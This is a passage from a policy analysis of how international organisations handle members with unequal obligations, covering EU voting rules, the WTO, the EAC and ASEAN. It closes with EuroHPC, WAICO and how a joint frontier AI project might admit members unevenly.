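Leaving some states out also changes which of the others can block a law. To block one on the basis of population, states must together represent more than 35% of the participants' population and include at least one state more than the minimum needed to reach that share. In the full Council, this takes four states. Among the 24 participants in the 2026 loan to Ukraine, Germany and France have about 36% of the population, so three states are enough. The absence of Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia made it slightly easier for the two largest states to block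 a decision.

Outsiders have the right to speak, so they can warn that a law would harm them, and a government considering joining can follow the negotiations. Outsiders normally pay only administrative costs, so there is little reason to give them a vote as well. EU Monitor's *Enhanced cooperation* notes that almost all participants usually vote in favour, because they asked for the cooperation together. But most uses of the procedure have required unanimity, so participants have rarely been able to outvote one another. The states that failed to agree on a financial transaction tax could have decided unanimously to switch to majority voting, but each kept its veto.

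### The euro and the Eurogroup

Article 139 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* lists the matters on which non-euro states lose their vote in the Council. These include rules on the use of the euro, exchange-rate agreements with other countries, appointments to the ECB's Executive Board, and penalties for excessive deficits. On these matters, a qualified majority now requires at least 12 of the 21 euro states, together representing at least 65% of the euro states' population.

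The suspension applies only to non-euro states, so France votes on whether Poland has an excessive deficit, but Poland has no vote on whether France has one. The treaty treats a euro member's deficit as a matter for the states that share its currency, and a non-euro state's deficit as a matter for the whole Council.

Euro finance ministers also meet on their own in the Eurogroup, usually the day before all the EU's finance ministers meet. The Eurogroup is informal and cannot make law, but its members can arrive at the Council with an agreed position. In her review of Rebecca Adler-Nissen's 2014 book on opt-outs, El Sehrawey reports that ministers have increasingly taken major economic decisions in the Eurogroup. Outsiders can hear the discussion and object in enhanced cooperation, but normally not in the Eurogroup. It does now invite ministers from all member states for some subjects, such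 as banking union.

### Parliament's undivided vote

Every member of the European Parliament votes on every law, including members from states that the law will not bind. *The enhanced cooperation*, a page by the French free-software association April, describes how the whole Parliament voted on the unitary patent, while only the ministers of the 25 participating states had to agree on the text.

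The main argument for letting all members of the European Parliament vote is that the treaties describe them as representatives of the EU's citizens, not of their states. They sit in political groups and usually vote with them, so a Danish Green has more in common with a German Green than with a Danish conservative. If members from some countries could not vote on certain laws, the balance between parties would change from one vote to the next. A law may also affect citizens of countries that do not take part, and those countries may join later.

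On the other hand, voters in the participating states must live with the law and often pay for it, but they cannot vote out the members from non-participating states who helped to decide it. Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia have 57 of the 720 seats. Suppose that members from the 24 participating states voted 350 to 313 for a law on the Ukraine loan, and all 57 members from the other three states voted against it. The law would fail by 370 votes to 350, although most members from the states that have to pay supported it.

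Such a solid national bloc is unlikely. The participating governments must also approve the law, so members from outside states can at most help to block it. The risk is larger for the euro, since non-euro states hold 164 seats, or 23%.

After Scotland gained its own parliament in 1999, Scottish members of Britain's House of Commons continued to vote on laws that applied only in England. From 2015 English members could veto such laws, but the Commons abolished this procedure in 2021. The government argued that it had added complexity and delay. Such a system would be harder to run in the EU, because the group of participating states differs from one policy to another.

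### The Banking Authority's double majority

Participants can also become too powerful in decisions that bind everyone. The European Banking Authority drafts detailed standards for banks in all member states and settles disputes between national supervisors. Each state's supervisor has one vote on the Authority's board. In 2012 governments decided to put euro-area banks under the ECB's supervision. The European Commission (2012) pointed out in its proposal to adapt the Authority that the voting rules needed review because the ECB would coordinate the euro states' position. Euro supervisors might otherwise vote as a bloc on rules for banks in London or Stockholm.

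*Regulation (EU) No 1022/2013* (2013) introduced a double majority. Technical standards and guidelines needed a qualified majority of the whole board, including simple majorities both of supervisors from states inside the banking union and of those from states outside it. Emergency decisions needed a simple majority overall and in each group.

For disputes and breaches of EU law, a panel of the chair and six members with no interest in the case proposed a decision. The board then needed the same three simple majorities to adopt it. The ECB's representative on the board had no vote. According to Parltrack's *2012/0244(COD) European Banking Authority (EBA)*, the Parliament's amendments were meant to prevent banking union states from having undue influence.

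As the number of outsiders falls, a double majority gives each one more power. When the ECB began supervising banks in November 2014, ten states were outside the banking union, and it took five of them to block a standard. Six are outside now: Czechia, Denmark, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Sweden. The table applies the 2013 rules to different numbers of outsiders.

| States outside the banking union | Outsiders needed to block a standard or emergency decision | Outsiders needed to block a panel's proposal |
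|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With six outsiders, Denmark, Hungary and Sweden could together block a standard for the whole EU, although they have less than 6% of its population. The drafters partly anticipated this problem. Once four or fewer states were outside, a panel's proposal would need only one outsider's vote, so the outsiders could block it only if they all opposed it. But if Denmark were the only outsider left, it could block a proposal alone.

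For standards and emergencies, the drafters put off the problem by requiring the Commission to review the voting rules when the number of outsiders falls to four. Lawmakers amended the voting article with effect from January 2020, but Better Regulation's *Article 44 Decision making* (2020) shows that standards still need a qualified majority. The review clause remains in the version of the regulation dated 31 December 2025 (EUR-Lex, 2025). Two of the six outsiders would have to join the banking union to trigger the review, which is probably some years away because none of them is close to adopting the euro.

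The double majority applies to the Authority's own decisions but not to the laws on which they are based. All 27 governments vote on those laws in the Council, where the euro states can outvote the rest, as Britain had feared.

### Do outsiders lose influence elsewhere?

A state with an opt-out expects to lose its vote on the policy concerned, but it might also lose goodwill in other fields. During Sweden's 2003 referendum campaign, the deputy finance minister, Gunnar Lund, guaranteed that Sweden would lose influence in farming, the environment and every other field if it rejected the euro. The reasoning was that other governments would see Sweden as a free-rider and avoid working with it.

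Naurin and Lindahl (2009), in *Out in the Cold*, tested this prediction. In three rounds, in 2003, 2006 and 2009, they interviewed 618 national representatives by telephone. The representatives came from Council committees and working groups in fields ranging from farming to foreign policy, and more than 80% of those approached took part in each round. Each was asked which states they cooperated with most often to develop a common position. The first state named received 10 points, the second 9, and so on. A state's average score was its "network capital".

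Sweden came fourth in all three years, and Denmark was close behind. Both were well ahead of Austria, Finland and Ireland, which are similar in size and use the euro. Britain was at the top with Germany and France. Britain, Sweden and Denmark, all outside the euro, often worked together, which could have raised their scores, so Naurin and Lindahl also counted only the answers from euro states. On that count, Sweden's score in 2003 was still more than twice Austria's. Among euro states' representatives, Denmark and Britain scored higher in the Economic Policy Committee than in other groups, the opposite of what the free-rider argument predicts.

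In 2003 the interviewers also asked directly whether staying out of the euro affected cooperation. Of 129 representatives, 102 said it made no difference. In the Economic Policy Committee only three of ten said so, and five of the other seven said it mattered only on euro-related issues.

The researchers worked from Gothenburg, which might have prompted interviewees to mention Sweden. To check this, they conducted a third of the 2006 interviews from Florence, and Sweden did slightly better in those. A more serious limitation is that the surveys do not show how popular the three states would have been inside the euro. Naurin and Lindahl acknowledge that Denmark and Sweden may have had other qualities that made up for a small penalty. A state can also be a frequent partner without getting its way. The last survey took place in 2009, before the debt crisis made the Eurogroup much more important.

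Adler-Nissen studied the same question through long interviews with 123 officials from Britain, Denmark, 11 other states and the EU institutions. In *Opting Out of an Ever Closer Union* (2011), she found that British and Danish diplomats worked hard to limit the effects of their countries' opt-outs. A British official said it was best to opt into a justice measure from the start, because this gave Britain full influence, and next best to signal that Britain would like to join later and negotiate the conditions. Danish officials tried to make up for being outside the euro by being especially constructive.

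These efforts did not always work. In *The Diplomacy of Opting Out*, Adler-Nissen (2008) found that some strategies reduced a state's marginalisation while others increased it. According to El Sehrawey's summary of her 2014 book, other officials saw opt-outs as a stigma. Britain openly challenged its exclusion from euro discussions and gained little. Denmark drew less attention to its opt-outs and kept its economic policy close to the euro area's, which earned it a better reputation but still only limited influence.

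The two bodies of research conflict less than they first appear to, because Naurin and Lindahl asked about committees where outsiders have a seat, while Adler-Nissen's strongest evidence of exclusion concerns the Eurogroup, where they do not. The diplomatic effort she describes may also help explain the high survey scores. If Danish diplomats are more helpful because they fear isolation, a survey will show Denmark's popularity but not the effort behind it.

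Adler-Nissen regards the stigma of opting out as a real punishment, whereas Naurin and Lindahl find no sign that it leaves a state with fewer partners. Britain is the most informative case, because it handled the stigma worse than Denmark but had more partners. Other governments probably needed the support of a large state whatever they thought of its opt-outs. A small state with less skilled diplomats might do worse, but neither study covers one that chose to stay out.

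### Four rules compared

Suppose an organisation has ten members. Six of them fund a laboratory and the other four stay out. One participant pays 40% of the cost, another pays 20%, and the other four pay 10% each. The first proposal is to expand the laboratory. The two largest contributors, one small contributor and all four outsiders support it. The second is to move the laboratory to another country. Every participant except the largest contributor supports it, and all four outsiders oppose it. Votes weighted by contribution need the support of participants who provide two-thirds of the money, and the other votes need more than half of those entitled to vote. The double majority requires more than half of all ten members, more than half of the participants and more than half of the outsiders.

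| Rule | Example | Expand the laboratory | Move the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders speak but do not vote | Enhanced cooperation | Fails, 3 of 6 | Passes, 5 of 6 |
| Votes follow contributions | ESM | Passes, 70% | Fails, 60% |
| Double majority | Banking Authority, 2013 rules | Fails among participants | Fails among outsiders |
| Every member votes | European Parliament | Passes, 7 of 10 | Fails, 5 of 10 |

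Letting all members vote is least suitable for spending decisions, because four states that pay nothing help to pass an expansion that half of the participants do not want. It works better in the European Parliament, because the participating governments vote separately and can reject the proposal.

Letting outsiders speak but not vote is a better default when the participants bear the costs and their decisions affect only them. But if moving the laboratory would pollute an outsider's river, the outsider could object but not vote. A double majority would protect it, but would also let outsiders block decisions that hardly concern them. The organisation could require a double majority only for decisions with effects outside the group, and replace it with a right to delay once only one or two outsiders remain.

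Voting by contribution reassures a state paying 40%, but here two states could approve almost anything with one small partner. ESA reduces this danger by starting a new phase of a programme only if two-thirds of the participants, contributing two-thirds of the money, approve it. Under that rule, neither plan for the laboratory would pass. The participants would have to negotiate a version acceptable to both the largest contributor and most of the smaller ones, or leave the laboratory as it is.

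## Does differentiation divide organisations or hold them together?

Voting rules can limit conflict between participants and outsiders, but unequal obligations may still drive members apart over time. Testing this requires countable signs of division.

| Sign | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exits | Members that leave the organisation | The remaining members may agree more easily |
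| Falling compliance | Breaches of rules that still bind a state | Weak rules are easy to keep |
| Multiplying exemptions | New exemptions beyond the earlier trend | Governments that agree on no new laws need no new exemptions |
| Rival organisations | Members that set up another body for the same job | The new body may do work that the old one cannot |
| Blocked decisions | Proposals that fail for lack of consent | Governments may drop a proposal before anyone records it |

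These signs can conflict. The EU lost a member in 2020 and has struggled to enforce its rules on border checks and deficits, yet in early 2023 it had fewer treaty exemptions in force than at any time since 2004.

### Safety valve or first crack

On one account, exemptions hold an organisation together because a government that cannot accept a policy can opt out of it instead of vetoing it or leaving. If this is right, vetoes and exits should become rarer after an exemption is granted, and the exemption should not lead other states to ask for their own.

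On the other account, each exemption encourages other states to seek their own. Jensen and Slapin's model of opt-out cascades gives one reason, and resentment of a neighbour that pays less is another. States outside a policy also lose their vote on decisions that still affect them, which hurts weaker states most. Evidence for this account would be a series of exemption requests from different states in the same field, each soon after the last.

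Comparing the exit rates of states with and without exemptions cannot show whether exemptions make states more likely to leave, because reluctant states are the ones that ask for them. Suppose that reluctant states each have a 10% chance of leaving their organisation, and that an exemption cuts this to 8%. Contented states have no exemptions and a 1% chance of leaving. The exempted states would leave at eight times the rate of the others, even though the exemptions had cut their exit rate by a fifth.

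### The euro and migration crises

A better test is to follow the same policies through a crisis. *Cascading opt-outs?* (Schimmelfennig and Winzen, 2023) does this for monetary union and for the Schengen and asylum rules, which were already the most differentiated parts of the EU. If exemptions make policies more likely to break down in a crisis, these should have broken down first.

In *Crises and differentiation in European integration*, Schimmelfennig and Winzen extended the trend from before each crisis into the years after it, and treated the gap between the predicted and actual figures as the effect of the crisis. If 150 exemptions were in force and the number had been rising by 10 a year, they would expect 170 two years later. If the actual figure were 200, they would attribute the extra 30 to the crisis. They also looked for effects on other policies and for delays in admitting newer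 members to the euro and Schengen.

They found excess differentiation after the euro crisis but none after the migration crisis. They argue that governments create exemptions when responding to a crisis with new treaties and laws, so a crisis alone does not produce them. The new exemptions mostly follow the old dividing lines. The euro crisis led to the ESM, the Fiscal Compact and the banking union, which bound euro members more than the rest. The distance between the two groups grew, but no country left the euro, and there was no cascade of participants dropping out.

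The migration result is weaker evidence of unity than it looks, because governments could not agree on a thorough reform of the asylum system and so had few new laws from which to exempt anyone. That deadlock was itself a sign of division, but it appears as stability in a count of exemptions. Schilin and Schramm (2024), in *Blurring the borders between insiders and outsiders*, also argue that the boundaries seem stable partly because researchers class every state as either in or out, whatever it does in practice. Finally, extending a trend assumes that it would have continued, and nobody can check this with only two crises.

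### Crises that exemptions could not solve

Differentiation can also fail to help when members most need a way out. Schimmelfennig considers two kinds of solution for a policy in trouble: a "Plus" version, in which willing members go further without the others, and a "Minus" version, in which unwilling members have to leave the policy.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz suggested that Germany and other northern members might leave the euro if governments could not reform the whole currency area, but the cost made this unattractive. Schimmelfennig notes that a pessimistic estimate put the damage from ending Schengen at 0.2% of GDP a year, while even optimistic forecasts put the damage from a euro break-up at about a hundred times as much. In a Plus version, some members would have shared a deposit insurance or unemployment fund, but a southern fund would have been too weak to support its members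 in a crisis, and a northern one would have supported countries that did not need it.

Asylum reform ran into the same problem. Greece and Italy, where many asylum seekers arrived, and Germany and Sweden, where many of them wanted to go, all hoped to pass on part of the burden. They could have shared it more fairly among themselves, but could not have reduced their combined burden without the countries that refused to take part. Those countries would also have benefited from a better-run system without joining it. Expelling them from Schengen might have been a credible threat while Schengen was a separate treaty, but it had since become part of EU law, and changing the EU treaties would have required their consent.

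In the dispute over judicial independence in Hungary and Poland, a stricter system that member states could choose to join would not have covered the governments that caused the concern, because they would not have joined. Leaving them outside the rule of law would have amounted to excluding them from the EU.

Asylum reform seemed to have collapsed when Schimmelfennig wrote in about 2021, but in May 2024 the Council adopted a reform by qualified majority, with Hungary and Poland voting against it. Governments still agreed on a common law, and no smaller group went ahead alone. The law lets each government choose whether to help overburdened states by taking in asylum seekers, by paying, or by providing other support.

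The 2026 loan to Ukraine is harder to reconcile with his argument. Twenty-four states shared a financial burden and excused three others, an arrangement he expects to be self-defeating. The arrangement was workable because the three have so little of the EU's population and income that the rest could cover their share. Bulgaria's later request for a partial exemption fits his argument better.

His choice of cases limits the conclusion. He studied policies already threatened with collapse, so he would have missed any that an earlier exemption had kept out of trouble.

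### What scholars expect

Researchers who know the field mostly favour differentiation. Kröger and Loughran, in *The benefits and risks for the EU of ‘differentiated integration’*, surveyed 95 political scientists, lawyers and sociologists, 68.3% of those they approached. Average support was 6.27 on a scale from 0 to 10. Just over half chose 7 or more, and 15.8% chose 3 or less. On average, they rated the benefits at 6.45 and the risks at 5.07.

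Scholars in eastern Europe were more sceptical, with 28.6% holding a negative view compared with 12.1% in western Europe. Supporters mostly valued practical effects such as deeper integration, which 72% considered a significant benefit, and more efficient functioning, which 66% valued. Among opponents, 73.3% were concerned about divisions, 42.9% about unequal rights and 28.7% about powerful states dominating weaker ones.

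The figures for opponents come from only about 15 people, so one respondent changes a percentage by six or seven points. The regional gap depends on seven or eight critics on each side. Kröger and Loughran also point out that scholars of the EU tend to favour integration, and people who expect differentiation to advance integration are likely to approve of differentiation. The survey is a useful list of what informed people hope for and fear, but it does not measure whether the EU has become more divided.

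### Stable but unfair?

The Norwegian political theorist Erik Oddvar Eriksen has developed the concern about domination into a general critique. In his view, a state is dominated when others can bind or seriously affect it through decisions it has no share in making. Differentiation can lead to domination because EU policies are closely connected, so states outside an arrangement still have to live with its decisions. Norway applies single market laws on which it has no vote. During the euro crisis, debtor states had votes but depended on creditors whose terms they could hardly refuse.

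Norway can be said to have consented, because its voters rejected EU membership in 1972 and 1994 and its government could withdraw from the single market. Eriksen answers that consent gives little control when withdrawal would be extremely costly. A single decision to join the single market cannot replace a say in the thousands of laws that follow.

Richard Bellamy and Sandra Kröger have defended differentiation on grounds of fairness. The EU's peoples differ in wealth and in what they want from government, so identical rules can also be unfair. If a majority had forced the euro on Denmark, Danes would have lost their currency despite having a vote in the Council. An exemption respects their choice, provided other member states do not use it to harm them.

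The domination critique is strongest where a state did not choose to be outside, as with Romania's long wait for Schengen, or cannot avoid the large effects of a decision. It is much weaker for Denmark's exemption from the euro, which Danish voters have confirmed. Norway's arrangement has lasted since 1994 and shows few signs of breaking up, but domination is a different problem from division, and members and associates may stay even if they are treated unfairly.

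### The group of six

In January 2026 the German finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, invited his counterparts from France, Italy, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands to form a group of the EU's six largest economies, known as the E6. They wanted faster progress on integrating capital markets, strengthening the euro, financing defence and securing raw materials.

Ministers who were not invited to the E6 objected. Ireland's Simon Harris said he preferred groups of countries with shared views to a club based on size, according to Știrile ProTV's *Motivul pentru care Irlanda luptă împotriva E6*. The same article quotes an EU diplomat who predicted that the new group would destroy the Eurogroup. Antena 3's *Ruptură în UE* reports that Cyprus's Makis Keravnos thought another separate structure would add to the fragmentation that members had agreed to end. *The new E6 format*, an analysis by the Berlin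 research institute SWP, mentions Ireland's fear of being presented with decisions already made.

Ireland also had a more specific interest, because European fund managers do most of their business there and in Luxembourg. Both countries opposed a single EU supervisor for the largest financial firms. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs the Eurogroup, said the E6 was temporary, informal and not a threat. Social Europe's *Why a Club of Six Nations Is Both Europe’s Best Hope* (2026) argued instead that the danger was a Union paralysed by its smallest members.

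The six have about 70% of the EU's population, so no law can pass by qualified majority if they all oppose it. But a law needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, so they would need nine more governments to pass one or to authorise enhanced cooperation. Their advantage is that they can agree on a position before the others have discussed the subject, much as euro members can in the Eurogroup.

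The first substantial result came on 9 October, when most EU finance ministers backed the main points of a plan for market supervision. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) would replace national regulators as supervisor of the most significant cross-border trading venues and clearing houses, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*. The European Parliament still has to agree to the law.

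By then Ireland held the Council's rotating presidency, and Harris was in charge of the compromise. Agence Europe's *Contrasting reactions from EU countries to plan for enhanced market supervision* reports that Luxembourg's finance minister, Gilles Roth, had objected that centralising supervision would "not solve the problem at hand". But his ministry welcomed the October agreement, according to the headline of Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on European Financial Market Integration at Ecofin* (2026). The text was evidently still open to change when it reached the small states.

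Some of their representatives felt they did not get equal treatment either. Exchanges below certain thresholds for trading and cross-border business would be exempt from ESMA's supervision. UA.News' *Most EU finance ministers back ESMA oversight compromise* names Germany's Deutsche Börse and Spain's main exchange operator as possible beneficiaries. Belgium opposed the exemptions because Euroclear, a large securities depository in Brussels, would come under ESMA and have to pay its fees.

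The E6 has so far exempted no state from any obligation, so it bears more directly on the fear of domination than on the effects of unequal obligations. The October result fits both sides' accounts. The Commission had proposed central supervision in December 2025, before the group existed, and nobody can observe what the 27 member states would have agreed without the group.

### The WTO's need for everyone's consent

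The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members and normally decides by consensus, which means that no member present objects. Some members also make agreements among themselves, as they did under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). In 1979, some GATT members signed a series of codes on subjects such as subsidies and technical standards, but most developing countries stayed out. When governments founded the WTO in 1995, they made most of these codes binding on every member. Like Schengen's later entrants, countries that joined the WTO had little choice but to accept these terms, so this is only weak evidence that smaller groups attract outsiders.

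Willing WTO members now have two main routes. The first is to change their own commitments and give the benefit to all members. In 1996, for example, 29 participants agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, telephones and similar products. The deal took effect only once its participants covered about 90% of world trade in these goods, which left few large exporters to benefit without cutting their own tariffs. The second route is to add an agreement to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty, which contains agreements that bind only the members that accept them. This requires the consensus of all members, including those that will not take part.

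The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement has been stuck on that second route. It would commit its parties to publish their rules on foreign investment and simplify permits, but it does not cover market access, investment protection or lawsuits by investors against states. More than 120 members supported it by February 2024, when ministers met in Abu Dhabi, but India and South Africa blocked its addition to the treaty. Turkey also objected, and the agreement had still not been added to it by the end of 2025.

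India argued mainly that members had dropped investment from their negotiations in 2004, that no consensus had ever put it back, and that a series of such deals would weaken decision-making by the whole membership. It put less weight on any harm the agreement would do to India. Developing countries also have a bargaining interest in opposing such deals, because rich members that can get agreements on new subjects in smaller groups have less reason to make concessions on farm subsidies. Supporters reply that many participants are themselves developing countries and that nobody has to join.

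This failure differs from a cascade. Every objector could have had an exemption, but that did not satisfy them because they cared about the precedent. In the EU, a qualified majority can authorise a smaller group to go ahead despite such objections.

Members have had more success where they did not need general consent. The United States blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, it could no longer hear cases. In 2020 the EU, China and others agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, and more than 50 WTO members now take part, counting each EU state separately. The arrangement is a sign of division, but it also limits the damage by giving participants a working appeal system, a benefit that a simple count of rival institutions would miss.

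### East Africa and Southeast Asia

Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda signed the treaty of the East African Community in 1999, two decades after an earlier community of the same three states collapsed. The treaty names variable geometry as one of its principles, but also requires the Community's main bodies to decide by consensus. Ministers later asked the Community's court whether the two rules conflicted.

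In an advisory opinion of April 2009, the court answered that variable geometry does not conflict with consensus, because it applies to how members carry out a decision rather than how they take it. Some may therefore proceed faster than others. The court added that consensus does not have to mean unanimity. The opinion prevents a slow member from holding back a decision it has already accepted, but it is less useful to a group whose plan the other members never agreed to.

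The East African Community faced this question in 2013, when the presidents of Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda began meeting without the other two members, Tanzania and Burundi. The three planned a railway and an oil pipeline and introduced a joint tourist visa. Tanzania's president, Jakaya Kikwete, complained to his parliament that the others were sidelining his country, but said Tanzania would not leave the Community. The split did not become permanent. In 2016 Uganda chose to send its oil through Tanzania instead of Kenya, and the Community has since grown from five members to eight.

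Variable geometry does not explain that recovery. The three states shared a transport route from the port of Mombasa, Uganda changed partners for commercial reasons, and new members joined for access to ports and markets. But the case shows that an exclusive group can cause real resentment without causing a member to leave, at least when the group's membership changes from project to project.

A more lasting strain may come from Kenya's trade agreement with the EU. East African leaders decided in 2021 that willing members could go ahead with it, and Kenya signed alone in December 2023. But the Community is a customs union with a common external tariff. If European goods enter Kenya at a lower tariff, its neighbours must either accept them on the same terms or check where goods from Kenya originated.

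The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) uses a narrower rule, "ASEAN minus X", in which X stands for the members not yet taking part. Its Charter allows this only for carrying out economic commitments, and only if members agree by consensus to use it. Members have applied the same idea by setting different deadlines. The six older members abolished most tariffs on trade among themselves by 2010, while Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam had until 2015, and until 2018 for some products.

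The formula cannot help with ASEAN's most divisive disputes, which concern security and politics. In July 2012, for the first time in 45 years, its foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement, because Cambodia, which held the chair, rejected wording on the South China Sea that the Philippines and Vietnam wanted. ASEAN has used differentiation only on subjects where its members already mostly agree, so its good record is weak evidence of how the formula would work elsewhere.

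### How often states leave

No member has ever left ASEAN, but exits from international organisations are rare in general. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019), in *Hello, Goodbye*, counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945, or about 0.4 per organisation. If these were spread randomly, about two-thirds of organisations would have had none, so one would expect ASEAN to have had none with or without its minus X formula.

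They also tested why states leave. States were more likely to withdraw when their foreign policy preferences diverged from those of other members, when other states had left, and especially when a powerful member had left. Nationalism at home was not the main factor in the past. None of these findings directly concerns unequal obligations, although an exemption might make diverging preferences easier to tolerate.

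Recent exits fit that pattern better than a cascade of exemptions. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, which had formed their own alliance in 2023, left the West African bloc ECOWAS together in January 2025, after military coups and the sanctions that followed. In January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal from 66 international bodies at once. Many of these were parts of the United Nations or small specialised groups, so these 66 cannot simply be added to the earlier 200.

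Exit rates alone would not show whether flexible or uniform organisations hold their members together better. Governments agree on exemptions where they already differ, and states that expect to dislike a strict organisation often never join and so are not counted as exits. A fair test would compare organisations whose members were equally divided at the start, and count the states that refused to join as well as those that left.

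## Could a joint AI project admit members unevenly?

No group of states has yet built a frontier AI system together, so there is no record of exits or exemptions to examine. Proposals for such a project, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) of 2023, have not been carried out. But states already share the kind of powerful computers a joint project would need, and they do so on unequal terms.

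### EuroHPC's shared computers

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body founded in 2018, buys supercomputers with EU and national money. EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* lists 39 participating states in late 2026: all 27 EU members and 12 others, including Britain, Israel, Switzerland and Turkey. Albania became the 36th in June 2025 (Western Balkans Info Hub, *Albania Joins the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2025), and Canada became the 39th on 30 October 2026 (OKDiario, *Es oficial*, 2026).

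EuroHPC has a budget of €8.2 billion, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. The EU provides about half, provided the participating states contribute at least as much, and each state decides how much to pay. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), the EU covers up to 50% of the cost of buying and running a top-class machine, or up to 35% for a less powerful one. The host state pays the rest, alone or with partners.

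The EU's share of a machine's computing time matches its share of the cost. If it pays 35%, it gets 35% of the time, and the host and its partners share the rest. The EU opens its share to researchers and firms from all its member states and from countries associated with its research programmes. Scientists from a state that has never funded a machine can therefore still get time, but they have to compete for it, whereas a host has a guaranteed share.

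The European Commission, acting for the EU, holds half the votes on EuroHPC's board, so no decision passes without it. How the other half is divided depends on what the board is deciding.

| Decision | States that share the other half | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a new member | All 39, equally | Commission and at least half the states |
| Choose where to put a machine | EU members only | Commission and a qualified majority of EU members |
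| Buy or sell a particular machine | Those that fund it, by contribution | 75% of all votes |

Decisions about that machine need a 75% majority, which requires the Commission and states that together provided at least half of the national money for it. A state that provided more than half can therefore block any decision, and can pass one with only the Commission's support.

Canada can vote on new members but not on where the supercomputers are placed, and it cannot host one because they must be in an EU member state. Its researchers can apply to use JUPITER in Germany, the world's fifth-fastest supercomputer, whereas Canada's fastest ranks 95th. Canada pays indirectly, by contributing €99.3 million over four years to the EU's main research programme.

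EuroHPC is now moving from supercomputers to AI "gigafactories", sites large enough to train and run very large models. The EU wants seven, at a cost of about €30 billion, mostly from private investors, who had until 12 November 2026 to bid. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* lets the EU pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating states must at least match this. A consortium, which may consist largely of private firms, pays the rest. If the EU and the states pay 17% each, together they get 34% of the computing time and the consortium gets 66%.

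The consortium manages everything itself, except that it needs the public funders' prior approval to change the site's ownership or strategic purpose, to move critical assets out of the EU, or to give access to foreign organisations that might threaten the EU's security.

EuroHPC shows that states will share computers on unequal terms. It allocates computing time but does not settle harder questions about AI, such as which models are too dangerous to train. Its members may also disagree about military uses. The 2021 regulation required users to focus on civilian applications, but the version in force since January 2026 does not.

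### The World AI Cooperation Organization and Carney's coalitions

China has taken a broader and lighter approach with the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. They include 12 Asian and 10 African countries, as well as Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to Arab48 (2026).

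In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the proposed organization's design with 14 other bodies and agreements on AI. They found that WAICO would admit any sovereign state without a test of political values and would focus on helping countries that lack AI. It scored one out of five for formal structure, a measure that counts a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

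They finished their draft in June, and WAICO has since gained a founding agreement and a list of members. But Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions no dues, votes or shared computers. The clearest benefit so far is China's offer of 5,000 AI training and seminar places to developing countries, which InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports. President Xi Jinping made the offer separately, the day after the signing.

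WAICO is open to every state, yet it started with ten fewer members than EuroHPC, which requires contributions and draws its members from the EU and associated countries. Serbia belongs to both. WAICO is only months old and may grow quickly. Still, the comparison suggests that light obligations alone do not guarantee a large membership, and that access to something scarce can attract states even when they must contribute.

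In his speech at Davos in January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney used the term "variable geometry" to mean different coalitions for different issues, and cited Canada's cooperation on AI with like-minded democracies as one example. He did not propose a joint AI project or unequal terms within one.

Canada has since followed this approach, pursuing computing and safety rules separately. It joined EuroHPC for computing, and its government has floated a "technology stability board" to regulate AI models internationally, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*.

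### Six parts of an AI project

A joint AI project could also have different terms for different parts. Kölliker's theory suggests that optional participation might work where participants can exclude outsiders from the benefits, because outsiders are then more likely to join. Its planners would also need to know how much damage one state could do to the others, and whether members could divide the work.

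| Part | Can members exclude outsiders? | Can one state harm the others? | Can members divide it? | Suitable terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing sites | Yes | Yes, by guarding a site badly | Yes, between sites | Optional funding, common security rules |
| Training runs | Yes, from the results | Yes, by creating a dangerous model | Between models, but hardly within one | Optional funding, common approval |
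| Model weights | Only while they stay secret | Yes, through a single leak | No | Common rules |
| Access to models | Yes | Yes, through misuse | Yes, by amount and type of use | Optional |
| Safety research | Only from unpublished results | Seldom | Yes, by topic | Common funding |
| Safety rules | No | Yes, by breaking them | No | Common rules |

Computing sites are the easiest part of a joint AI project to make optional. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that AI chips are physical objects, so their owners can keep others from using them. Computing time is also a private good, so members can share it in proportion to what they pay.

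*Training runs* produce the models. States could fund separate runs, such as one for medicine and one for materials science, much as ESA's members fund separate satellites. But members cannot train a frontier model with only half the money it requires, so a frontier programme needs enough subscribers before it starts. Members that do not pay for a run could still be harmed if it produces a dangerous model, so they should have a say in whether it goes ahead.

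*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and can often remove its safeguards. Sastry and colleagues note that trained models are easy to share. The weights therefore stop being a club good once someone leaks them. Members cannot reverse a leak, so every member that handles the weights must follow the same security rules.

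*Access to models* is much safer to offer on unequal terms. A member can use a model over a secure connection without holding the weights, and the project can cut off any member that misuses it. Some risk remains, because a user can train an imitation on the model's answers.

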